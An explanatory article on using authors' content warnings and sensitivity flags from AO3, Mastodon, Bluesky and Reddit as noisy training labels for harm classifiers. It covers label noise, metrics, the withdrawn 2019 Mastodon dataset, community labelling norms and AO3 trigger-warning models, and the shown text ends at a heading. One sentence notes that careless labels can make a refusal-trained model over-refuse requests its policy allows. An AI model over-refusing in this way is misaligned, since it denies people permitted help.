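# Content warnings and sensitivity flags set by authors as training data for harm classifiers

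## What author-applied labels are and what a harm classifier needs

Many online platforms let people mark their own posts as sensitive. A fan fiction writer can warn readers that a character dies, and someone posting a photograph can flag it as adult. An author-applied label is a warning or flag that the person who made or posted the content attaches to it. Researchers have collected such labels, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, to train harm classifiers, which are models that decide whether a text or image belongs to a category of harmful or sensitive content.

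A content warning, which many researchers call a "trigger warning," is a short notice that an author puts in front of a post. Hachyderm is an instance of Mastodon, one of the independently run servers that make up that social network. Its help page, *Content Warnings*, describes a post about current or past wars whose author has put the words "descriptions of war violence" in front. Readers see only those words and choose whether to click through to the rest.

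A researcher who files the post as a positive example of violence gets a useful training example if the author described bodies in a street. If the author wrote a dry paragraph on casualty statistics, the model would learn to classify casualty statistics as violent content, because it receives the text and the mark without the reason for the mark. Mastodon also copies the warning onto each reply by default, so a reply consisting only of "thank you for writing this" enters the dataset as violence too, while another user's account of the same battle, posted without a warning, enters it as harmless.

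### How a classifier learns from a label

Supervised training of a text classifier uses texts that are each paired with the label the model should give. The model reads each text and outputs a number *p* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the label applies. A loss function turns the gap between *p* and the recorded label into a penalty. The usual one, cross-entropy, equals −log *p* when the recorded label is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) when it is 0. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across the dataset.

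Suppose the model gives the war post *p* = 0.9. With the author's warning on record, the penalty is 0.11. If the warning is deleted and the text stays the same, the penalty for the same output rises to 2.30, about twenty times as much, and training now pushes the model towards calling the post harmless. The procedure never checks the label against the text. Differences between the recorded labels and the labels the items should have, under whatever definition is in use, are called label noise.

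After training, developers pick a threshold above which the model flags an item, then test the model on items held back from training. Suppose the test set has 100 stories, 20 of them with a violence warning, and the classifier flags 16 stories, 12 of which carry the warning. Precision is the share of flagged items that have the label, here 12/16 = 0.75. Recall is the share of labelled items that the classifier flags, here 12/20 = 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67, and it falls sharply if either is low.

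When a classifier covers more than one category, its evaluators have to choose how to combine the scores. Suppose 2 of the same 100 stories also carry a warning for animal cruelty, and the classifier never flags animal cruelty, so its F1 there is 0. Macro-F1 gives each category equal weight: (0.67 + 0) / 2 = 0.33. Micro-F1 pools the decisions from both categories first, which makes 12 correct flags, 4 false ones and 10 misses, for a score of 0.63. Missing every animal cruelty story therefore halves macro-F1 but lowers micro-F1 only from 0.67 to 0.63.

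All of these scores compare a model with a set of labels, whereas Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators per passage whether short pieces of fan fiction needed a particular warning. For racism, two annotators gave the same answer on 83% of passages. One said yes to 44% and the other to 49%, so random answers at those rates would match about half the time, and kappa is (0.83 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.66. For war, one pair agreed on 77% of passages, but their kappa was only 0.08 because they said yes to just 12% and 18%, and most of their agreement would be expected by chance.

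In refusal training, by contrast, developers train a language model on requests paired with suitable responses so that it learns to decline certain requests and answer the rest. If they use author labels to help decide which requests the model should decline, a careless label can contribute to over-refusal, where the model declines requests that its policy allows.

### Who made the label

Labels on a post can come from sources other than its author. Readers report content they think breaks a rule or lacks a warning. Moderators, paid or volunteer, rule on those reports and can change what other users see. Outside annotators, who may be paid people or other models, label content for a dataset. They follow written instructions, often a harm taxonomy (a list of harm categories with definitions).

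Authors, readers, moderators and outside annotators know different things about a work. The author knows the whole work and its purpose. A reader's report is an allegation from someone who may have read only one scene. Moderators on many sites see a skewed sample because they mainly review what has been reported. The Archive of Our Own (AO3), a large non-profit fan fiction archive, does no prescreening and reviews only reported content, according to its *Terms of Service FAQ*. Outside annotators usually see the least of the work but have the clearest instructions. Wiegmann and colleagues showed their annotators five sentences at a time, with a definition of the warning, two sample passages and a persona to adopt, such as a person who has suffered through a death and wants notice before reading about one.

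Platforms often let several of these groups write to the same field. According to X's *Your media settings*, an author can mark a photo or video as Nudity, Violence or Sensitive. X may also mark media itself, after a report or through automated detection, and may change an account's settings so that future posts are marked too. A researcher who treated every mark as the author's judgement would be training partly on the output of X's detector.

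Bluesky's design makes it much easier to separate authors' labels from other people's. Under the AT Protocol, the open standard Bluesky runs on, an author's self-label is stored in the author's own post record. Labels from anyone else are separate signed objects that name the account that issued them, according to AT Protocol's *Labels*. The account name doesn't show how the account chose the label, since Bluesky suggests community voting and AI models as alternatives to a team of moderators.

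### What each interface records

AO3 has the most elaborate of the four systems described here. Its *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025) lists four specific warnings: Underage Sex, Rape/Non-Con, Graphic Depictions of Violence, and Major Character Death. An author whose work contains one of these must either use the matching warning or select "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings", which means that any of the four might be present. Authors use this opt-out to avoid spoiling a plot twist, for example, and can combine it with a specific warning. A sixth option, "No Archive Warnings Apply", means on its own that the work should contain none of the four beyond a brief reference.

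These labels have three states, while a binary classifier needs two. A specific warning looks like a 1 and "No Archive Warnings Apply" looks like a 0, but a refusal to warn is neither. Some authors select both "Major Character Death" and "No Archive Warnings Apply" to say that there is a death but no other warning applies. A script that read the second label as a zero for every warning would wrongly record no death.

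Volunteer moderators also add the opt-out when they confirm that a required warning is missing and the author does not fix it. They never add or remove specific warnings, so those always come from the author, though sometimes after an email from the moderators.

Some of AO3's rules depend on facts that can't be found in a single scene. A work needs no death warning if the character who dies comes back in a later chapter that is already online, but it does need one if the character comes back in a sequel, even though the death scene could be identical in both cases.

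AO3 authors can also write "additional tags" in free text. AO3's *Tag Wrangling* describes a system designed to let users put any tag on a work in exactly the form they want. These tags cover many more subjects than the four fixed warnings, including eating disorders, animal death and racism, but the volunteers do not enforce them. Some describe chapters that the author never wrote, as in AO3's example of a work tagged "X dies at the end" in which nobody has yet died.

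Mastodon stores content warnings in a text field called `spoiler_text` and has a separate yes/no sensitive flag that hides attached media behind a blurred thumbnail. Writing a content warning turns the flag on for any media in the post. The field accepts any text, and Mastodon's user guide recommends it for summaries and for collapsing long posts as well as for warnings. In a sample post in the developer documentation, the words "Greatings ahead" hide the message "Hello world". A rule that counted every filled-in `spoiler_text` as a sign of harm would include this harmless greeting. Mastodon's software sets the sensitive flag to false when an app sends a post without specifying it, so a false value may not reflect anyone's decision.

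Bluesky's *Labels and moderation* permits authors five self-label values: `porn`, `sexual` for less intense sexual content, `nudity`, `graphic-media` for violence and gore, and `!no-unauthenticated`, which hides a post from logged-out users and doesn't describe its content. The four descriptive values mainly govern warnings on images. An author who writes about suicide or quotes a racist speech has no self-label for it. The list is short partly by design, since Bluesky cautions against the "aggressive policing culture" that can form around self-labelling. A fixed list spares researchers the work of interpreting free text, but this one omits most of the categories they might want.

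Reddit's NSFW ("not safe for work") mark is a single yes or no. Reddit's content policy asks for labels on graphic and sexually explicit material, among other kinds, and the same mark covers them all, so a positive example could be a nude or a car crash. PRAW's *SubmissionModeration*, the documentation for a Python library that researchers use to collect Reddit data, shows that both a post's author and the moderators of its subreddit (a topic community) can set or remove the mark. The mark does not show which of them acted last. Reddit marks spoilers separately, so they are easier to tell apart from sensitive material than on Mastodon, where one text field is used for both.

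How people use these controls also varies from one community to the next, even where the software is the same.

### Why researchers want these labels

The most obvious reason to use author-applied labels is their quantity. PAN, a series of research competitions in text analysis, built its 2023 task from AO3 works whose authors had added free-form warnings. PAN's *Trigger Detection 2023* offered 307,102 works for training and about 34,000 more for validation and testing, with 32 possible warnings per work. The organisers used distant supervision, which means they produced training labels by rule from existing data, so nobody had to read the works to label them.

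Most research groups cannot label passages by hand on anything close to that scale. Wiegmann and colleagues started with 36 warnings but found that checking every passage for all of them was infeasible on a reasonable budget. They settled for eight warnings and 4,135 passages, and checked each passage for only one warning. At three votes per passage and an average of 33 seconds per vote, the labelling comes to more than a hundred hours.

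Those hours are also hard on the annotators, because the passages are about abduction, war and racist abuse. The team set no deadlines, spread the work over six weeks in small batches and met the annotators every week, partly to see how they were coping. Author labels greatly reduce the amount of disturbing text people have to read, though somebody should still check a sample.

An author can also label a whole work from memory, which an annotator with a five-sentence excerpt cannot do. Some fan fiction is as long as a book, and the relevant content may fill only one page. AO3's volunteers ask anyone reporting a missing warning to quote the scene, because they may be unable to find it if someone reports only that an 80,000-word work "contains rape".

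To use author-applied labels as training data, researchers usually have to assume that a label means "harmful" and that its absence means "harmless". In PAN's files, each work has a row of 32 ones and zeros, and the organisers treat the author's choices as the correct answers. A work gets a zero for animal cruelty if its author thought about it and found none in the story, but also if its author never thought about it.

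The platforms' own rules give little support to either half of the assumption. AO3's warnings mean "may contain", so an author may warn for a major character death in a story where everybody lives. The inference from no warning to "harmless" is weaker still, and the AT Protocol's designers ruled out a similar one for their own labels. The protocol's specification states that when a moderation service retracts a `spam` label, the retraction does not mean that the post is not spam, only that everyone should disregard the earlier label. A training set with two values cannot store the difference between "no label" and "not spam", and both are recorded as zero.

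## How labelling norms differ between communities

Mastodon servers run much the same software and give authors the same two controls, a warning text and a sensitive flag. But each server's administrators write their own rules, and each server attracts different users. In 2019 a research team released a dataset of millions of Mastodon posts that treated the flag as meaning the same thing on every server. Mastodon users objected, and the publisher later removed the team's paper.

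### The 2019 Mastodon dataset

Social media companies train their filters on moderation records that outside researchers cannot see. *Mastodon Content Warnings* (Zignani, Quadri and colleagues, 2019) presents a dataset intended as a public substitute. The team's program worked back through the public timelines of English-language servers and collected 5,877,355 posts, each with its sensitive flag. The team labelled a post "inappropriate" if its flag was on.

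Every server shows its rules to people who register, so the team assumed that users know what their community considers unsuitable and mark their own posts accordingly. They released the descriptions of 363 servers along with the posts, so that other researchers could judge each mark against the rules its author had accepted.

The figures below come from the removed paper, and nobody can recheck them because the dataset no longer exists. Among the ten servers with the most posts, the share of marked posts ranged from 0.002% on social.lescorpsdereve.space to 19% on switter.at, a server for sexual content. The lowest figure is doubtful because 0.002% of that server's 73,289 posts is one or two posts, too few to fit the paper's report that a few people there produced most of the marked posts. Without that server, the range is 0.5% to 19%, a nearly fortyfold difference.

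Zignani and colleagues measured how concentrated the marking was with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and close to 1 when one person contributes almost everything. Among people who had marked at least one post, the index was between 0.825 and 0.859 on all ten servers. Those people made up at most 1.4% of a server's users. The researchers suggested that the heavy markers might be malicious people who publish unsuitable material, or users who know the feature and the local rules and want to spare others. They left the question for later work. The answer matters for training, because in the second case the dataset labels posts by the server's most considerate users as "inappropriate". In either case, a model could learn to treat the habits of a few prolific writers as signs of sensitive content.

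Pooling the servers' posts also changes what the mark mostly refers to. By the paper's counts, switter.at supplied about 12% of the posts on the ten servers but about 35% of the marked ones. A classifier trained on the pool would learn much of what counts as "inappropriate" from one adult community and apply that standard to everyone else's posts.

To study the language, the team dropped every post with a picture or a link, because the mark might refer to the picture or the linked page. That left 2,313,981 English posts, 8.9% of them marked. The marked posts were about twice as long as the unmarked ones, with a median of 148 characters against 73. The team then listed words that appeared only in marked posts. On mastodon.social, a general-purpose server, they found sexual slang and references to drugs. On octodon.social, which leaned towards technology, they found explicit sexual words and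 spoilers for films and television series. Zignani and colleagues concluded that a community shapes what its members think may hurt people, but the spoilers suggest a simpler reading, that many of the marks had nothing to do with hurting anyone.

### The open letter

On 20 January 2020, more than 40 people, many of them server administrators or academics, signed *An Open Letter from the Mastodon Community* (2020). Harvard's Dataverse repository had already taken the dataset down. The signatories also wanted the paper retracted, and objected to both its method and its ethics.

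On method, the signatories argued that the team had misunderstood what content warnings are for. People on Mastodon put warnings on posts about politics, illness, injury and bigotry so that readers can prepare themselves, which the signatories called an act of courtesy. People also put warnings on posts about food, because some readers have eating disorders, and use them to hide spoilers or the punchline of a joke whose set-up is in the warning. The signatories also cited evidence from the paper itself, where the words that the team presented as typical of inappropriate posts included "cauliflower" and "cheesesteak", both from mastodon.social, as well as "medication" and "healthcare".

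Mastodon's founder, Eugen Rochko, made the same point about the paper, writing that a platform that trained such a filter on Mastodon posts would lose all its discussions of eye contact, alcohol, US politics and Star Wars. Somebody replied that harassers on Mastodon rarely put warnings on their bullying and hate speech. Together, the two remarks describe a training set with badly inverted labels, where a recipe could be labelled harmful and a threat harmless.

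The signatories knew the practice first-hand, and several ran servers, but they did not count anything. Nobody has established what share of the 2019 marks were courtesies and what share covered material that an outside annotator would also call sensitive. On switter.at, the second group may well have been larger. The letter does establish that both kinds were present, and a model trained on the dataset could tell them apart only by the words of the post.

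The ethical objections were easier to check. Zignani and colleagues said they had anonymised users by hashing their account identifiers (replacing each one with a scrambled code), but they left in the web address of every post, which contains the username. The letter also quotes the terms of Scholar Social, a server that requires researchers to submit their protocol and ethics paperwork before collecting data without each user's consent. The signatories accused the team of ignoring those terms and counted 10,487 of the server's posts in the dataset.

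### Why the publisher removed the paper

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the paper by Zignani and colleagues on 6 July 2019. A notice dated 29 November 2022, almost three years after the letter, now replaces its abstract.

AAAI's *Statement of Removal* (2022) presents the paper's removal as an agreement between the authors and the publisher, and lists legal and ethical reasons for it. Collecting and releasing the data broke terms of service and privacy law. An ethics committee at the University of Milan found violations of its code of ethics and of Articles 5 and 89 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, because an illustration showed a user's name and profile identifier. The team had also released other people's posts under CC0, a licence that gives up the owner's rights, although the team did not hold those rights. AAAI asks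 readers not to cite the paper.

The stated reasons for the removal do not include the misreading of content warnings. AAAI says the removal was "due in part" to the data violations, so there may have been other reasons, but the removal does not prove that the labels were wrong. The case against the labels rests on the signatories' statements about their own practice and on the cauliflower.

### Measured rates of marking

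Bin Zia, Castro and colleagues (2025) later collected Mastodon data for *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* without treating the flag as a sign of harm. They sampled 25 servers of above-average size and 25 of below-average size, and gathered 219,577 public posts from March to June 2023. Authors had flagged 11,074 of the posts (5.04%), and about 9% of the people who posted had flagged at least one.

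| Where | Share of posts marked by authors | Source |
|---|---|---|
| switter.at (sexual content) | 19% | Zignani and colleagues, removed |
| octodon.social (technology) | 10.3% | Zignani and colleagues, removed |
| mastodon.art | 6% | Zignani and colleagues, removed |
| mastodon.social (general) | 5.42% | Zignani and colleagues, removed |
| mamot.fr | 0.6% | Zignani and colleagues, removed |
| 50 servers together, 2023 | 5.04% | Bin Zia and colleagues |
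| kinky.business, the highest of the 50 | 20.16% | Bin Zia and colleagues |

The two studies selected servers differently and covered different years, but found similar rates of marked content, with around 5% overall or on a large general server and around a fifth on the server with the most marks. This gives some support to the removed paper's broad pattern, but not to its individual figures.

Bin Zia and colleagues also tried to predict which posts users had flagged as sensitive. For each server, they trained a small multilingual language model on 128 of its posts, a number they thought a volunteer administrator could label. The average macro-F1 for the sensitive flag was 0.53. The same method reached 0.63 for harmful posts, as scored by the Perspective API (a service that rates text for toxicity), and 0.69 for posts from self-declared bots. They attributed the poor result for the sensitive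 flag to users having different ideas of what is sensitive.

That is probably part of it, but rarity could explain much of the gap. At a rate of 5%, 128 posts include about six marked with a warning, compared with about ten harmful posts and about 25 from bots, and the scores rise in the same order as the number of positive examples. A model that never predicted a warning would score about 0.49 on a server with the average rate, so 0.53 represents very little learning. The models also read only text, while the flag often concerns a picture. When servers with similar content shared model parameters but not posts, the score rose to 0.58, so some of what people mark is evidently common to several servers.

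### What shapes a norm

Server rules account for some of the differences. *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024) notes that some Mastodon communities allow explicit content only behind a warning, some are dedicated to it, and some forbid it. Under Mastodon's *Community Standards*, adult performers are welcome but must mark all adult content as sensitive. On a server that bans such content, moderators delete it, so the remaining flags are on milder posts. *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (2019) reports that many servers prohibit posting spoilers without a warning and that many more explicitly allow it. The same remark about a film's ending could therefore be a positive training example on one server and a negative one on another, even if both authors follow their server's rules.

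Written rules only partly explain how labelling norms differ. In *Federating Governance*, Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong (2026) analysed 28,910 rules from 6,660 Mastodon servers, which ranged from a single user to more than two million. Rules against harassment, hate speech and illegal content dominated at every server size, so servers agree fairly well on what to forbid. Warnings usually concern content that a server permits, where local custom can vary much more. Muralidharan and colleagues also caution that moderators may not enforce rules as written.

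Labelling norms depend largely on who authors expect to read their posts. An author who expects readers with eating disorders may put a warning on a photograph of dinner, which other authors might find absurd. According to the Hachyderm server's guidance to users, people most often use warnings for spoilers and accessibility, so a researcher looking for examples of violence may find few among posts with warnings.

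The interface also influences how authors use warnings. According to The Daily Dot, Rochko apparently accepted Mastodon's content warning feature because it was useful for hiding television spoilers. The button in the posting box is labelled "CW", but an author can use it for the first half of a joke. The software then stores the post as "sensitive", which the Milan team's dataset changed to "inappropriate", although the joke's author agreed to neither label.

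People also learn when to warn by watching others and by being told off. This became visible in November 2022, when at least 70,000 people joined Mastodon within a couple of weeks of Elon Musk buying Twitter. Many of the newcomers thought warnings were for suicide, addiction, violence or nudity. The Daily Dot reported that they found warnings on eye contact, cars, jobs and travel, and were asked to add their own. One wrote of being scolded for not putting a warning on "dinner". During the US midterm elections, a server for artists asked members to hide all political posts behind warnings. This was a strong suggestion in its code of conduct, but the moderators added that they would limit the accounts of people who frequently posted heavy political content without a warning. Limiting an account would keep its posts off the public timeline.

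After a notice like that, an author may put a warning on a political post only to stay visible. Longer-standing users also disagreed among themselves. The developer v buckenham defended warnings on heavy or merely boring subjects, and described the endless arguments about them as communities trying to find a consensus. The blogger Karl Voit thought warnings on ordinary topics were making the feature less useful.

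This dispute was sharpest over race. Some Black users who joined Mastodon in the same period objected when other users asked them to put posts about racism behind warnings. They saw the requests as sparing white readers a subject that Black people cannot avoid. The argument for such warnings is that readers who have suffered racism themselves may want to choose when to read about it. The 2020 letter had listed racism among the topics that people warn about, but it described the warning as something an author may add "at their own discretion". A stranger's demand puts pressure on the person describing the racism to give up that discretion.

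These requests would distort a racism classifier trained on the warnings. Posts with a warning would tend to be accounts of racism by people who object to it, while racist abuse would mostly have no warning because its authors don't want to protect readers. If some Black authors gave in to the requests and others refused, their posts would also be labelled differently even though the content might be identical.

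### What posters told interviewers

Posters are often unsure themselves. In *Understanding the Perceptions of Trigger Warning and Content Warning on Social Media*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 social media users in the United States, aged 21 to 33. They recruited through a graduate student mailing list, a computer science chat server, their own social media accounts and a Reddit forum on mental health, then chose the 15 from 181 survey responses to get a varied group. All had seen warnings, and eight had posted one.

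The team held the interviews over video, and each lasted 50 to 90 minutes. They had planned to ask how trigger warnings differ from content warnings. After six interviews they had found no meaningful difference in how participants used the two terms, so they rewrote the questions for the remaining nine to contrast posting with viewing. They then coded the transcripts by theme.

The main difficulty for posters was that they knew of no common standard for what needs a warning. One participant observed that a paper cut might badly upset one person while another would need to see real gore. Some people reacted by warning inconsistently, or hesitated to warn at all. Zhang and colleagues sorted the topics that came up into 11 types. Participants generally agreed on seven of them:

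- violence and abuse
- suicide and self-harm
- hatred of marginalised groups, including racism
- flashing images that can set off epileptic seizures
- grief, illness and death
- political content
- immigration and deportation

Only some participants mentioned the other four categories, which were phobias, disasters and war, mass shootings, and distressing audio. War, the subject of Hachyderm's example, is in this group. Gun violence appears in both groups, under violence in the first and under mass shootings in the second. Even 15 people of similar age in one country produced overlapping categories and did not all mention the same ones, so labels from millions of strangers are unlikely to follow a single definition.

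Participants also described many ways of giving a warning. Some put it in capitals at the top of a caption and others in hashtags below the picture. Eight mentioned using the first image of a slideshow as the warning, and people who make videos sometimes say it aloud. On Reddit and the chat platform Discord, people use the spoiler tag to cover distressing material. A script that reads only the platform's sensitive flag would record many of these posts as unmarked even though their authors had warned carefully, and the Reddit posts might go into the dataset as plot spoilers.

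The wording of warnings also varies. Twelve of the 15 said that a vague warning does not give viewers enough information to decide whether to view the content, while three worried that a very specific one can itself cause distress. One wrote "SA" for sexual assault and "ED" for eating disorders, which avoids showing the full words but assumes that readers know the abbreviations. Authors equally concerned for their readers may therefore write anything from a bare "TW" to a full description, and a researcher sorting warnings by category will be unable to place the bare ones.

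Some participants also said they might leave off a warning because they feared the platform would show the post to fewer people. The study did not test whether warnings have this effect.

The sample is too small and too close to a university to show how common any of these habits are. It is better evidence of people's reasons for them, most of which are not recorded in the data. Seven participants wanted platforms to prompt authors to add warnings. One suggested a checkbox or a question that appears while the author is writing the post.

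### AO3 and Bluesky

AO3 requires every author to pick a warning or openly decline to give one, so warning is a routine part of publishing there. On Mastodon, posts carry no warning unless the author adds one. "No Archive Warnings Apply" on AO3 is therefore better evidence that a work lacks the content covered by the warnings than an empty warning field is on Mastodon. This applies only to AO3's four fixed warnings, because the free-text tags that PAN used are optional.

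AO3 readers choose a story, usually after seeing its tags, whereas Mastodon posts appear in a timeline mixed with everything else. That may be part of why Mastodon users put warnings on posts about food, while AO3's required warnings cover only subjects such as rape and the death of a major character.

Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* (2025) permit consensual adult sexual content "when appropriately labeled", so posting a pornographic image without a label breaks a rule. Bluesky does not require warnings on photographs of food and has no self-label for them. The labelling requirement should make the adult self-labels more uniform in meaning than Mastodon's flag, because authors are all answering roughly the same question.

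Many authors still leave the label off. In November 2025 Bluesky added an option to report unlabelled adult content, and it received 83,270 such reports in six weeks, according to its transparency report (Bluesky, 2026). Some reports may have been mistaken, and several people may have reported the same post, so this is not a count of unlabelled posts. Bluesky says it does not remove or demote posts for carrying an author's label, and that it plans changes in 2026 to encourage accurate labels.

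Bluesky also scans every uploaded image and video and adds its own labels, which makes self-labelling hard to measure from the published totals. The company applied 16.49 million labels in 2025, more than 95% of them automatically. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) found that the median pornography label arrived within seconds of the post. Users who notice this may reasonably leave labelling to the automated system.

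Bluesky's automatic labelling misses many harmful posts. Singh and colleagues reviewed 1,000 random posts by hand and considered 27 of them harmful under Bluesky's definitions. Bluesky had labelled six of the 27. In the categories it labels automatically, such as pornography and gore, it had caught six out of ten. These numbers are small, and they don't show whether users had marked the missed posts themselves.

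An earlier study, *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf, Tyson and colleagues, 2024), found that 4.21% of posts from April 2024 carried at least one label. That is close to the Mastodon rates, but these labels came from labelling services, some run by Bluesky and others by volunteers, rather than from the people who wrote the posts. The most common label over the whole collection marked images without a text description. None of the three sources gives a figure for self-labels, although researchers could count them from public post records.

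## Building classifiers from fan fiction warnings

AO3 readers search and browse by tag, so authors describe their stories in far more detail than the four fixed warnings require. *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem* (Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues, 2023) turned those free-text tags into training labels for about a million stories. Its pipeline is the most developed of its kind, and other researchers have reused its data and list of labels.

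The team downloaded every public work posted between August 2008 and August 2021, a total of 7.9 million works with 58 billion words of text and 53 million tags. The tags included 9.7 million different wordings.

### A list of 36 warnings

The team needed a short list of categories because 9.7 million were too many to train a classifier on. They based the list on university guidelines that advise lecturers on when to warn students about course material. They found usable guidelines at Cambridge, Manchester, Michigan, Nottingham, Reading, Stanford, Toronto and York, merged near-synonyms, and dropped any subject that appeared in only one of the eight.

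The result has 29 specific labels, such as kidnapping, animal abuse and transphobia, in seven groups: aggression, abuse, discrimination, mental health, sexual content, pregnancy and medical. Each group also has a general label for anything that fits the group but none of its specific labels, which brings the total to 36. Slavery and cannibalism, for example, go under general aggression. Researchers who want an easier task can use the seven groups alone.

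The list therefore comes from lecturers and the labels from fan fiction writers, and the two groups don't always warn about the same things. The team checked this using tags with an explicit marker such as "tw" or "cw". Authors had used such tags 62,316 times, and the finished method labelled 56% of those uses. Most of the other uses had wordings too rare for the method to handle. The rest were mainly warnings about subjects missing from the list, such as politics and the police.

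### From a tag to a label

Two annotators sorted the 2,000 most common tags by hand. These tags made up 52% of all tag uses. The annotators worked separately, discussed every disagreement and revised their guide. One of them then labelled all the tags again. About 620 of the 2,000 were warnings.

Many of the guide's rules are judgement calls. "Weapons" gets no violence label because the tag only implies violence, but "Gun Violence" gets one. "Possible Character Death" counts as death even if the character survives, grief counts as mental health, and male pregnancy counts as pregnancy. Tags such as "You Have Been Warned" and "Additional Warnings In Author's Note" get no label because they don't name a subject. A story with a careful warning in the author's note could therefore appear in the data as having no warning.

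For rarer tags the team relied on AO3's volunteers, who are known as tag wranglers. The volunteers pick one standard tag for each idea and link other wordings to it as synonyms. They also link standard tags to broader ones, and file each under the fandom it belongs to (the book, film or series that inspired the story) or under "No Fandom" if it is in general use. Wiegmann and colleagues illustrate the process with a real tag, "#abuse (like a LOT of abuse)", which gets its label in four steps:

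1. The volunteers have linked the tag to the standard tag "Abuse" as a synonym.
2. "Abuse" has no broader tag above it and belongs to "No Fandom", so the program lists it as a possible warning. About 5,000 standard tags meet these two conditions, including holidays and languages.
3. The annotators go through the 5,000, discard the ones that are not warnings, and give "Abuse" the label *abuse*.
4. The label passes down to every synonym and narrower tag, including "#abuse (like a LOT of abuse)". Where a narrower tag needs a different label, the annotators cut the link and start again from there, so "Sexual Abuse" and everything below it get *sexual abuse*.

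The story then has a 1 in its abuse column. The 1 doesn't record the author's emphasis on "a LOT", and a tag for a passing mention of abuse would produce the same value if the volunteers had filed it under "Abuse".

Using both methods, the team could classify 41 million of the 53 million tag uses. The methods cover about 2 million wordings, but only 14% of these received one of the 36 warning labels, and the rest were not warnings. The methods miss nearly all wordings used only once, because volunteers link a tag only after it has appeared three times.

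To test the graph method, the team compared its labels with labels assigned by hand. The two agreed on 94% of the 2,000 most common tags and 96% of a sample of 1,000 less common ones. But only 146 tags in the second sample were warnings, so a method that never found a warning would have agreed on about 85% of that sample. The results show that the method usually labels a tag as a person would, but the comparison didn't test whether authors' tags match their stories.

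### Which stories stayed in the dataset

Wiegmann and colleagues then removed most of the collection. A work can meet several of the conditions below, so the numbers overlap.

| Works removed | Number in the collection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No warning found | 4.7 million | To keep the dataset small and on topic |
| More than 10% of tags unclassified | 4.7 million | An unclassified tag might be a warning |
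| Fewer than 3 tags | 2.3 million | Authors who tag little rarely add warnings |
| Not in English | 751,000 | The models were for English |
| Fewer than 100 reads | 751,000 | Usually poor writing |
| Fewer than 5 "kudos" (likes) | 632,000 | Usually poor writing |
| Published before 2009 | 246,000 | Mostly moved from older sites, with unreliable tags |
| Under 50 words | 122,000 | Usually placeholders for links or pictures |
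| Over 93,000 words | 79,000 | Outliers |
| More than 66 tags | 8,000 | Outliers |
| Duplicates | 8,000 | Repeated text |
| More than 100 chapters | 3,000 | Outliers |

This left 1,092,322 works. The team used 90% for training and split the rest equally between validation (choosing settings) and testing.

The paper is inconsistent about how many AO3 works have warnings. In the introduction, about half of the 7.8 million works have one. The corpus statistics list 2.8 million works with a specific warning, 281,000 with a general one and 4.7 million with none, so about 40% have a warning. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The 4.7 million figure is also doubtful, since the paper reports that every tag could be classified on more than half of the works.

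Every story in the test has at least one warning, so the scores don't measure how often a model wrongly flags works without warnings. When a model wrongly flags violence in the test, it does so on a story that the author tagged for something else, such as suicide or pornography. If a model wrongly flagged one in ten of the 4.7 million unwarned works, it would raise 470,000 false alarms, but its published precision would not change.

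The training data also included no stories with none of the 36 warnings, and Wiegmann and colleagues acknowledge that the models might not work properly on stories that need no warning.

### How well the models predicted the tags

The team trained four kinds of model. A support vector machine (SVM) and XGBoost use weighted counts of words and short phrases. The SVM adds up evidence for and against a label, while XGBoost combines many small decision trees. RoBERTa and Longformer are neural language models that process words in context, but they take in only the first part of a long text.

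| Model | How much it reads | Macro-F1, 36 labels | Micro-F1, 36 labels | Macro-F1, 7 labels | Micro-F1, 7 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Whole story | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| SVM | Whole story | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa | First 512 tokens | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Longformer | First 4,096 tokens | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

With 36 labels, XGBoost had a pooled precision of 0.72 but a recall of 0.40, so it missed 60% of the warnings authors had given. Combining the labels into seven groups raised its recall to 0.58.

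The pornography label raises the pooled figures because it is by far the most common, on 616,971 works, and XGBoost scored 0.88 on it. The rarest label, body-shaming, is on 265 works, which leaves about 13 in the test set, and all four models scored zero on it. XGBoost reached only 0.05 for classism, 0.06 for ableism, 0.14 for sexism and 0.17 for racism. A harm classifier would need these categories, but fan fiction writers seldom tag them.

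A label's rarity only partly explains a low score. Violence is the second most common label, with more than 155,000 works, yet XGBoost scored only 0.33 on it. It scored 0.63 on childbirth, a label that also covers pregnancy and has fewer than a third as many works, and 0.53 on incest. Words such as "pregnant" and "brother" probably help the classifier identify these subjects, and an author is unlikely to overlook a pregnancy when choosing tags. Violence ranges from a slap to torture, and authors have to decide for themselves how much of it deserves a tag.

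The team also looked separately at works where at least two tags supported every label, reasoning that an author who mentions something twice is more likely to mean it. XGBoost's macro-F1 stayed at 0.30. Its micro-F1 rose to 0.82, but the team attributed this to the pornography label, which often has three or more supporting tags because authors tag sexual practices in great detail.

### Long stories

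An author's warning covers the whole work, and half of the works in this dataset have more than about 3,000 words. RoBERTa's input is limited to 512 tokens, or about a page. If a murder happens in chapter nine, the training example contains only the opening, perhaps a scene at breakfast, with the label *death*. This harms both training and prediction, because in both cases the input may not include the content that the warning refers to.

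The scores by length fit this explanation. On works shorter than 512 tokens, RoBERTa was the best model, with a micro-F1 of 0.53 against 0.36 for XGBoost. On works longer than 16,000 tokens, RoBERTa fell to 0.34 and XGBoost rose to 0.49. Word counts are a crude way to represent a story, but they cover the whole text, including later chapters.

Longformer scored about 0.1 higher than RoBERTa on the validation data but lower on the test data, even though it can process eight times as much text. The team reports that Longformer failed to generalise but doesn't give a cause.

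### A detector for violence alone

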